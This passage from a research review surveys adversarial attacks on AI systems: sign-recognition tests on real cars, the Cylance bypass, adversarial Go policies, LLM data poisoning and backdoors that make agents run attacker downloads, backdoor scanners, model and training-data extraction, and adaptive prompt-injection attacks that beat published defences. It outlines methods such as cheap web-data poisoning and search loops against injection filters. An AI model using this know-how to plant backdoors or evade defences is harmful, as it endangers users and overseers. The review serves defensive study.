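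Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered inputs. The best defended CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended one. Bunzel compared defended models with undefended versions of the same design and found that the defended ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. A hospital that adopted a defended classifier would make more mistakes on ordinary patients in exchange for protection against attacks that might never happen.

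Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation for the slow progress. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 picture is made up of 3,072 numbers. By one measure of dimension, real photographs of a class vary in about 10 independent directions, while an ordinary network's set for that class varies in about 3,060. A set that large fills nearly all of the space of possible images, so almost any picture is close to one the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the best were far from the human figure of about 10. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that shrinking the sets would make a network robust. It also seems doubtful that making a network robust would bring its sets into line with human categories, since *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned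 categorization* (2026) found that robust ImageNet classifiers need not sort images as people do.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

Tests on benchmarks and home-made classifiers don't show whether the attacks work on products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, reports the first large-scale test on cars that people can buy. The researchers borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, each from a different popular brand. One car displayed only stop signs, two displayed only speed limits, and one displayed both.

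The attacker in this test had no access to the cars' software. Such an attacker uses a publicly available model to design a pattern, prints it, sticks it on a sign and hopes that it transfers to the unknown system. Wang and colleagues chose three published methods that had already transferred between research models, including the one from Eykholt's group. All three were hiding attacks, which are meant to stop the system from detecting a sign. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked about as well as reported, or better.

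The researchers designed each attack using two public detectors and tried it on every sign that each car could read, which gave 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed every unaltered sign.

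Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run. The other two worked on every run, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. One of the two successful methods had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so the car was more vulnerable to it than the research models had been.

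Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars remember signs they have detected, which is one likely reason for the failures. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. A car with such a memory needs to recognise the sign only once during its approach.

Suppose the approach contains *m* moments at which the car could detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at moment *i* with probability *fᵢ*. If the moments are independent, the chance of beating the whole system is:

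- for a hiding attack, *f₁* × *f₂* × … × *fₘ*, because it must succeed every time
- for an attack that makes a false sign appear, 1 − (1 − *f₁*)(1 − *f₂*)…(1 − *fₘ*), because one success is enough

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, a hiding attack that must work at all five succeeds about 3% of the time, while an appearing attack that must work at least once succeeds about 97% of the time. Earlier papers had averaged success over video frames, which would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues tested printed signs outdoors on the research models the attacks were designed for, then applied a version of this calculation. The success rate of the method from Eykholt's group fell from 56.8% to 6.6%.

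Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the only car they attacked successfully had it. Some attacks probably also failed because the cars' unknown software differs from the public detectors, but the manufacturers don't publish enough to check.

The result is reassuring for drivers, but it has limits. Three failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time even if an attack worked on 63% of drives, so the tests don't safely rule out any single combination. The low speed also favoured the cars. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but about 2 seconds at 30 mph, and by the formula a shorter approach makes hiding easier. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States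 in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands from which they drew their four test cars, although they tested only one model from each.

They also didn't try to make the cars detect false signs. They calculated that one published method for doing this had a success rate of 64.2% against research models it was not designed for, compared with 12.4% for the hiding attack from the same paper. A manufacturer therefore could not use the rooftop test as evidence that its cars resist false signs.

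### A malware scanner with a favourite game

A malicious file is easier to deliver to a classifier than a doctored road sign, because the file arrives unchanged and weather doesn't affect it. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning to decide whether a program was malicious. According to SC Media, Skylight's researchers analysed the product's engine and model and found a bias in favour of a popular video game. They copied text strings from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files, without changing the malicious code.

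An attack on Cylance's malware scanner got all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 past it. In a wider test, the same method worked on about 85% of malicious files, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. In Cylance's own tests, it worked on 50%. CERT/CC judged that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate.

The bias came from a feature that made the product trust certain programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms about the game. If so, a change that improved the product's average results also created the vulnerability. Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal" and updated its model. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reported that the update removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The method was public before the fix because Skylight had not warned the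 company, as Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*.

### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

Cylance's product might have failed because it wasn't good enough yet, but that can't explain KataGo's failure. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and played far better than any human. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible continuations.

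Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters, and training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

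The program that attacks the Go AI KataGo plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

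This weakness did not show in KataGo's record against normal opponents. A win rate is an average over the games that people and programs actually play, and players who are trying to play well rarely form these rings. Image classifiers can have the same gap between average and worst-case performance. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network that had 94.78% accuracy on normal pictures and 0% under attack. The Go result shows that a system can perform very well on average and still have such a weakness, so a high average is not evidence that there is none. It doesn't show that every strong system has one, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

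KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One of the other defences alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other used a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness.

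| Defence | Search steps per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

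The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. The new attacker that won 81% against the nine-round defence was nearly harmless once the program searched more, but training it took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Tseng and colleagues concluded that blocking any one known attack takes few resources, and that their defences failed because they did not generalise to variants that a human would handle just as easily.

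Although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. After they published the ring trick, other players used it to beat KataGo and several rival programs.

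## Laboratory tests of poisoned data, tampered components and copied models

Customers who test an AI system before accepting it mostly check whether it does its job. A system with poisoned training data or a tampered component can still pass, because it misbehaves only when a trigger appears. Copying a model or its training data need not alter the system. Researchers study these attacks by planting the fault or copying the model themselves, then measuring how well the attack works and how often a defender notices.

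### Buying a place in the training data

Developers train large models on text and pictures from millions of websites they don't control. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed two ways an outsider can get chosen material into this training data.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Their second attack exploits Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker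 who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later.

Developers can guard against swapped pictures with a provenance check. The dataset's maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check. It reliably catches swapped pictures, but it also rejects pictures that a website has innocently resized and misses any that were malicious when the maintainer first listed them.

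### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of poisoned data an attack needs depends on the size of the training set. Researchers at the time usually stated that amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. By that measure large models looked safer, because they train on more text and the same share would require more poisoned text.

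The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the rest trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

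The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant visible gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

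The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if a 0.1% share were necessary. The last row shows a hypothetical model trained at the same ratio.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
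| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | about 12 million | 0.000002% |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the training set grows, while the developer collects text from more places where someone could have planted it. Growth would protect models if success depended on the poisoned share of the data instead, because few attackers could place 12 million documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples, whether the model also saw 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

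The poisoned share of the training data still matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the damage to a model's performance on clean text grows with that share, roughly as a power law.

The figure of 250 is easy to misuse because it comes from a limited experiment. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant and is of little use to a thief. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the hypothetical one in the table. The experiment also stopped before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers also tested a similar backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly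 weakened it.

### From gibberish to a harmful command

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and examined whether it survived post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. Its trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so an employee of that company would supply it without noticing.

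The largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of requests without the trigger, and they did as well as clean agents in ordinary ability tests, so an acceptance test made of normal tasks would have passed them all.

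The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a change log that mentioned the rule as a fact. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2% in the largest agent. Prose is also harder to filter out of the data than conversations, which have a format that a program can search for.

However, the 92.7% result required about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string that the attacker must plant where the agent will read it. The agent then produced the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This figure comes from a single training run. Nobody in these experiments used 250 documents to plant a dangerous backdoor in a finished agent.

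Placing half a million documents on the web is a large job, since most of them would never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for comments posted under web pages, using stored copies of pages so as not to harm real sites:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- Of the comments placed there, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text from the page.
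- Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplied together, these leave about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 comments into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have a comment section. A program could do that. Getting 500,000 comments in would mean trying about 380 million pages, which would be much harder to do unnoticed. Even the smaller attack may take more than 190,000 pages, because these comments averaged under 40 words and the documents in the 250-document experiment were far longer.

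Graf and colleagues also found that the effect can fade. They used comment-style poison to make models favour one brand over another. In the largest model they trained, the poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Some developers have another model rewrite their training text. In a test, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

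Studies conflict on whether clean training removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), one round of clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that had worked every time still worked 7% to 20% of the time after a developer fine-tuned the model, and a version designed to persist worked 21% to 74% of the time. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that almost never worked until harmless further training strengthened it. A developer who relies on later training to remove a backdoor therefore has to test whether it is gone, but usually doesn't know which trigger to test with.

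Filtering has so far done poorly at removing poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text on a dataset in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. In most configurations, the programs caught none of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned data can survive filtering, and some of the defenders in that study knew the attack and its target.

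Better provenance records might help, for instance by marking which words on a page came from the site's owner and which came from someone else. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to text from others, but they haven't tested this. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. A rule against running downloaded programs without approval would have stopped their attack whatever the trigger was.

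### Tampered models, adapters, tools and memories

Most companies download or rent a model rather than train one, then add other people's components to it. An attack can come through these components without involving any training data that the company could inspect.

A downloaded model consists of parameters and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malicious code in the files so that loading the model runs it. Malware scanners are the first defence against this ordinary malware, but they can't find a backdoor in the parameters because it contains no code. An adapter, a small file of extra parameters that adjusts a larger model to a task, can also carry a backdoor, so approval of the larger model doesn't cover the adapter.

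*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors that make an agent leak data through its tools. The triggers were combinations of words that could turn up in a user's request, and they worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration. With triggers of two or more words, at most 0.3% of ordinary requests set off the backdoor and the models lost less than 1% on a standard benchmark, so a tester who sent 100 ordinary requests would probably see nothing wrong.

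Tool descriptions and agent memory can carry an attack even when the model itself hasn't been tampered with. An agent decides how to use a tool by reading the supplier's description of it, and the supplier can hide an instruction there. Many agents also keep notes for later sessions. If a malicious email causes an email assistant to note falsely that a customer has new bank details, the assistant may act on that note weeks after someone has deleted the email. Scanning the model's parameters can't reveal either attack.

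Digital signatures help with part of this. A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, so it would expose a tool description changed after the company approved it, or an adapter swapped on a download site. It doesn't show that the contents are harmless. The developer in Hu and colleagues' experiment would have signed the poisoned agent in good faith. A single signature is also no use for an agent's memory, which changes every day. The company would need to log the source of each entry so that it could remove the bad ones.

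### How often scanners miss a backdoor

A company that holds a model's parameters can scan them for backdoors. The longest series of trials comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. Several teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the parameters and tends to fail on large models. The other works backwards from the model to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, which takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

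In one TrojAI round on language models, four teams' best detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. A less reliable trigger may still be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker backdoors hardly affected detection. Reese and colleagues also found that clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors and cause false alarms. They found too that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone.

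Microsoft's February 2026 scanner can look for backdoors without examples of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, and a prompt made of the special markers in the model's chat format often gets them to repeat fragments of those examples. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out recurring strings and checks how the model reacts to each. A real trigger makes the output unusually predictable, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. According to AI News (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response.

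Two detectors from late 2026 gave very different results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examined how fine-tuning had changed each model's parameters. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looked for models poisoned to misbehave on one task. For the figures below, the detector was given the task to check.

| Detector | Poisoned models missed | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
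| Microsoft's scanner, fixed responses | 5 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after a correction | 0 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| *Localize-and-Detect*, three runs | 44 to 47 of 108 | 1 of 30 |

The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because each was tested on different models and different attacks. The numbers of clean models are also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. Before it was corrected, the detector in the second row flagged two of the same six clean models, both of which had been trained with an unusual setting. In the third row, most of the models the detector missed had weak attacks. It missed between four and eight of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time.

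The tests of all these detectors used backdoors that researchers had planted by known methods. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one premise of Microsoft's scanner, that a poisoned model leaks its trigger, on a model with a backdoor triggered by a certain kind of enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with that trigger. Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and recommends it as one defence among several. A clean scan can lower a company's suspicion of a model but can't rule out a backdoor, given the proof that a supplier can plant some that nobody can feasibly detect. A company that rents its model can't run such a scan because it never holds the parameters.

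### Copying a model through its own interface

Model extraction can train an imitation on the target model's answers or recover the target's parameters, which *From Models to Services* (2026) calls exact extraction. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that researchers showed in 2016 that they could copy simple models closely with a moderate number of queries, and that by 2024 others had recovered some of the parameters of commercial language models.

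*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six imitation attacks, each limited to 1,000 queries. One of them, Model Leeching, produced a copy that averaged 61% accuracy over six sets of tasks, nearly the best of the six, but scored lowest on how closely its answers resembled the original's. That copy would satisfy a rival who wants a cheap substitute, but an attacker who wants to practise on a copy before attacking the original needs close resemblance. A company that relies on a single figure for "extraction" can therefore misjudge which of these threats it faces.

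An attacker can identify the model behind an application with far fewer queries. *From Models to Services* describes a tool called LLMmap that does this for 42 model versions, with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions. Someone planning to attack the email assistant could use this method to find out which model to practise on, provided they can see the assistant's replies.

The usual assurance step is to limit and monitor queries. A limit makes copying harder, but one strict enough to stop a 1,000-query attack would also stop many paying customers, and an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. Requests have to be monitored in groups because each one seems normal by itself, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out. *Caliber* (2026) argues that even then, monitoring can't reliably distinguish copying from heavy legitimate use, since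 the volumes and types of question overlap. A supplier can therefore show that it has slowed copying, but has little basis for claiming that it would detect it.

### Recovering training data and detecting membership

A language model learns to predict the next token, and it memorises some training passages exactly. To recover such a passage, an attacker gives the model the beginning and lets it continue. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a common test, which prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a training passage and counts the next 50 as recovered if the model reproduces them. Larger models memorise more, and they memorise repeated text most. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an early attack recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including sensitive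 ones, and later work nearly reconstructed whole books from models with public parameters.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards meant to stop commercial models from reproducing their training text. The researchers tried to extract books from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3, and obtained copyrighted text in varying amounts. They used different settings for each model, so the amounts aren't a fair ranking. The developers have since released newer models, and the result doesn't show whether those can still be made to reproduce books.

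Such a privacy test needs a comparison group. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will reproduce almost any text if the prompt already contains it, which can look like a leak. The tester should run the same procedure on similar passages that were not in the training data, and count as memorisation only what exceeds that baseline. The result covers only the passages and prompts tried, so it can prove a leak but can't rule one out. Removing duplicates before training should reduce the risk, because repetition strongly affects memorisation.

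Membership inference attacks try to determine only whether a record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method, in which the attacker trains several imitations of the target model, some with the record and some without. The attacker learns how their answers differ and checks which group the target resembles. With language models, attackers often measure perplexity instead, because a model tends to predict text it was trained on better than other text. The signal is weak in large models, which are trained on most texts only a few times.

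Membership inference, which tries to identify the records a model was trained on, works better when the model has been fine-tuned on a small private dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared a range of methods on fine-tuned models. In one comparison, the best method identified about 5% of the records in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those that were not. Most of the other methods identified 2% to 3%.

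What that means for a patient depends on how many of the candidates were in the data. If an attacker checks 1,000 people and the hospital trained its model on 100 of them, the best method would correctly name about five and wrongly name nine. Most of those named would not have been in the data, but the five patients would still have lost their privacy. An attacker who already suspects that a particular person was in the data is more likely to be right. The hospital can run the same attacks before release, since it knows who was in the data. A low score would show only that the methods it tried work poorly on that model.

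## Laboratory tests of language-model defences

A company that rents its model often relies on defences that somebody else built and tested. Many published tests of such defences are static: the tester runs a fixed list of known attacks and reports the share that succeed. An adaptive attacker instead revises the attack in response to the particular defence. The same defence can stop almost every attack in a static test and let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, so readers need to know which kind of test produced a success rate in order to interpret it.

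*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers use the word for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers use it for one who tries something, watches the result and tries again. Some tests described as "adaptive" involve only one of these.

### The attacker's loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps:

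1. Propose some candidate attacks.
2. Score each one by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the way of proposing candidates in light of the scores, and start again.

Scoring is the hard part, because an attacker who learns only whether each attack succeeded can do no better than guess if the first few hundred fail. Chen, Zhang and Tramer point out in *Learning to Inject* that this problem is especially severe for prompt injection, where the attack must produce a particular tool call with the right details, which random text almost never does. Attackers therefore also score partial progress. Against the email assistant, a message that got the assistant to open the contracts folder would score higher than one it ignored, even if neither got a file sent.

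Nasr and colleagues tested the defences with four kinds of attack. In their search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of earlier attempts with their scores and wrote eight new attempts, which a second model graded from 1 to 10. The program kept the best attempts of several different lengths and types so that the search didn't narrow to one idea too early, and it stopped after at most 800 queries. In their reinforcement-learning attack, training adjusted the attacking model's parameters to make high-scoring wordings more likely. Their gradient attack calculated which words to swap, much as attacks on image classifiers calculate which pixels to change. Gradient attacks need access to the target's internals and are still unreliable for text, so they used this method on only one defence. For the fourth attack, they recruited more than 500 people through an online contest.

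### Twelve defences attacked in 2025

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, reported attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure where they could, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences.

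Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Both defences emphasise the user's request, which doesn't help when the attacker presents the malicious action as a step the request requires. The third, RPO, adds wording that its designers optimised against jailbreaks, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

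StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks on the other two succeeded in every case tried. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly succeeded by imitating system-level messages, which the model still followed. Training on a fixed collection of attacks had failed in the same way for image classifiers years earlier. The method of Mądry and colleagues, which computes new attacks against the model throughout training, did help image classifiers.

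With Gemini 2.5 Pro running the agent, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful messages read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop real notes. PIGuard already had this problem, since the agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks with it and 74% without it. However, the attacker had an unusual advantage because it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt.

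Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats the text as safe if the model returns the key. The attacker got past it by redefining the terms of the user's task instead of openly replacing the task. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the suspicious text. On one model, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design and could write instructions that took effect only in the run with the user's actual request.

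The table gives results on AgentDojo for two models. The static test used one standard attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
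| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the 90% figure. Nasr and colleagues believe they could break it too with a larger budget, but they didn't test this. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because injections could not have succeeded in most of the tasks they chose. The study therefore does not show how well those designs resist an adaptive attacker.

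The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, and the participants beat every one. The search attack was also tried on 29 combinations of defence, model and task. It succeeded on 69% of them, while the participants as a group succeeded on all 29. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people shared the work and the search attack was run only once on each combination. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

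How well a defence did in the contest also depends heavily on whether one counts the share of attacks that worked or whether any worked at all. On one challenge, 11.1% of submissions worked against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro agent and 0.4% worked once MELON was added, a 96% reduction. By the second measure the defence failed, since an attacker needs only one working message to steal a file.

### Low static rates on small models

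*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), an earlier paper from the *PIPETTE* team, found a similar gap. It tested seven defences on two small models, first with fixed attacks and then with six adaptive ones. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but the worst adaptive attack succeeded up to 50% of the time.

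However, the two figures come from different sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks needed far more resources, so the team ran them on only 40, chosen because the undefended model had already proved vulnerable on them. Some of the rise may come from that choice. The last column of this table allows a safer comparison, between each defence and the undefended model on the same 40 cases. Each figure is an average over all the attacks of that kind on the model Qwen3-4B.

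| Defence | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA, the team's own defence | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The three existing defences have similar figures in the static column. Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard gave no protection on average, while MetaSecAlign cut the attack success rate by more than half. A company choosing between them on the static figures could not have seen this difference. RETA did best, but its designers also ran the test.

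### A check in ordinary code

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported a striking result for a filter on a chatbot's output in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secret codes into the chatbot's hidden instructions and had another language model try to extract them, with ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. The paper covers nine configurations, one of them undefended, and more than 20,000 attacks.

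In the first 25 rounds none of the defended chatbots gave up all its secrets. Under longer attack, five defences collapsed:

- a filter on incoming messages, in round 39
- written security rules, in round 49
- markers around the user's text, in round 84
- a stated order of priority among instructions, in round 247
- security rules at both ends of the prompt, in round 277

In these failures, the attacker got nothing, or a few harmless phrases, for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then got nearly everything in a single round. A test that stopped before that round would have shown no sign of the coming failure.

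One defence never leaked. It used ordinary code to compare each reply with the hidden instructions and block any reply that repeated part of them. Deep and colleagues argue that checking replies this way is easier than filtering incoming messages, because the check only has to look for a few secrets, while there are endless ways to ask for them. An attacker also can't persuade the code to ignore its rule.

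The argument is sound, but the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Like the filter, the code that counted leaks searched for exact strings from the hidden instructions, so both would have missed a secret that the chatbot encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they tested only single messages, not longer conversations. Their totals are also unclear, because they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks against the two configurations that included the filter but report 15,000 attacks.

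A further result weakens the claim that only the output filter worked. Deep and colleagues ran 5,000 more attacks against all the other defences combined, without the filter. Twenty-three attacks extracted some information, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret is worth 0.30, so no reply contained a complete secret. Several of these defences had failed when used on their own.

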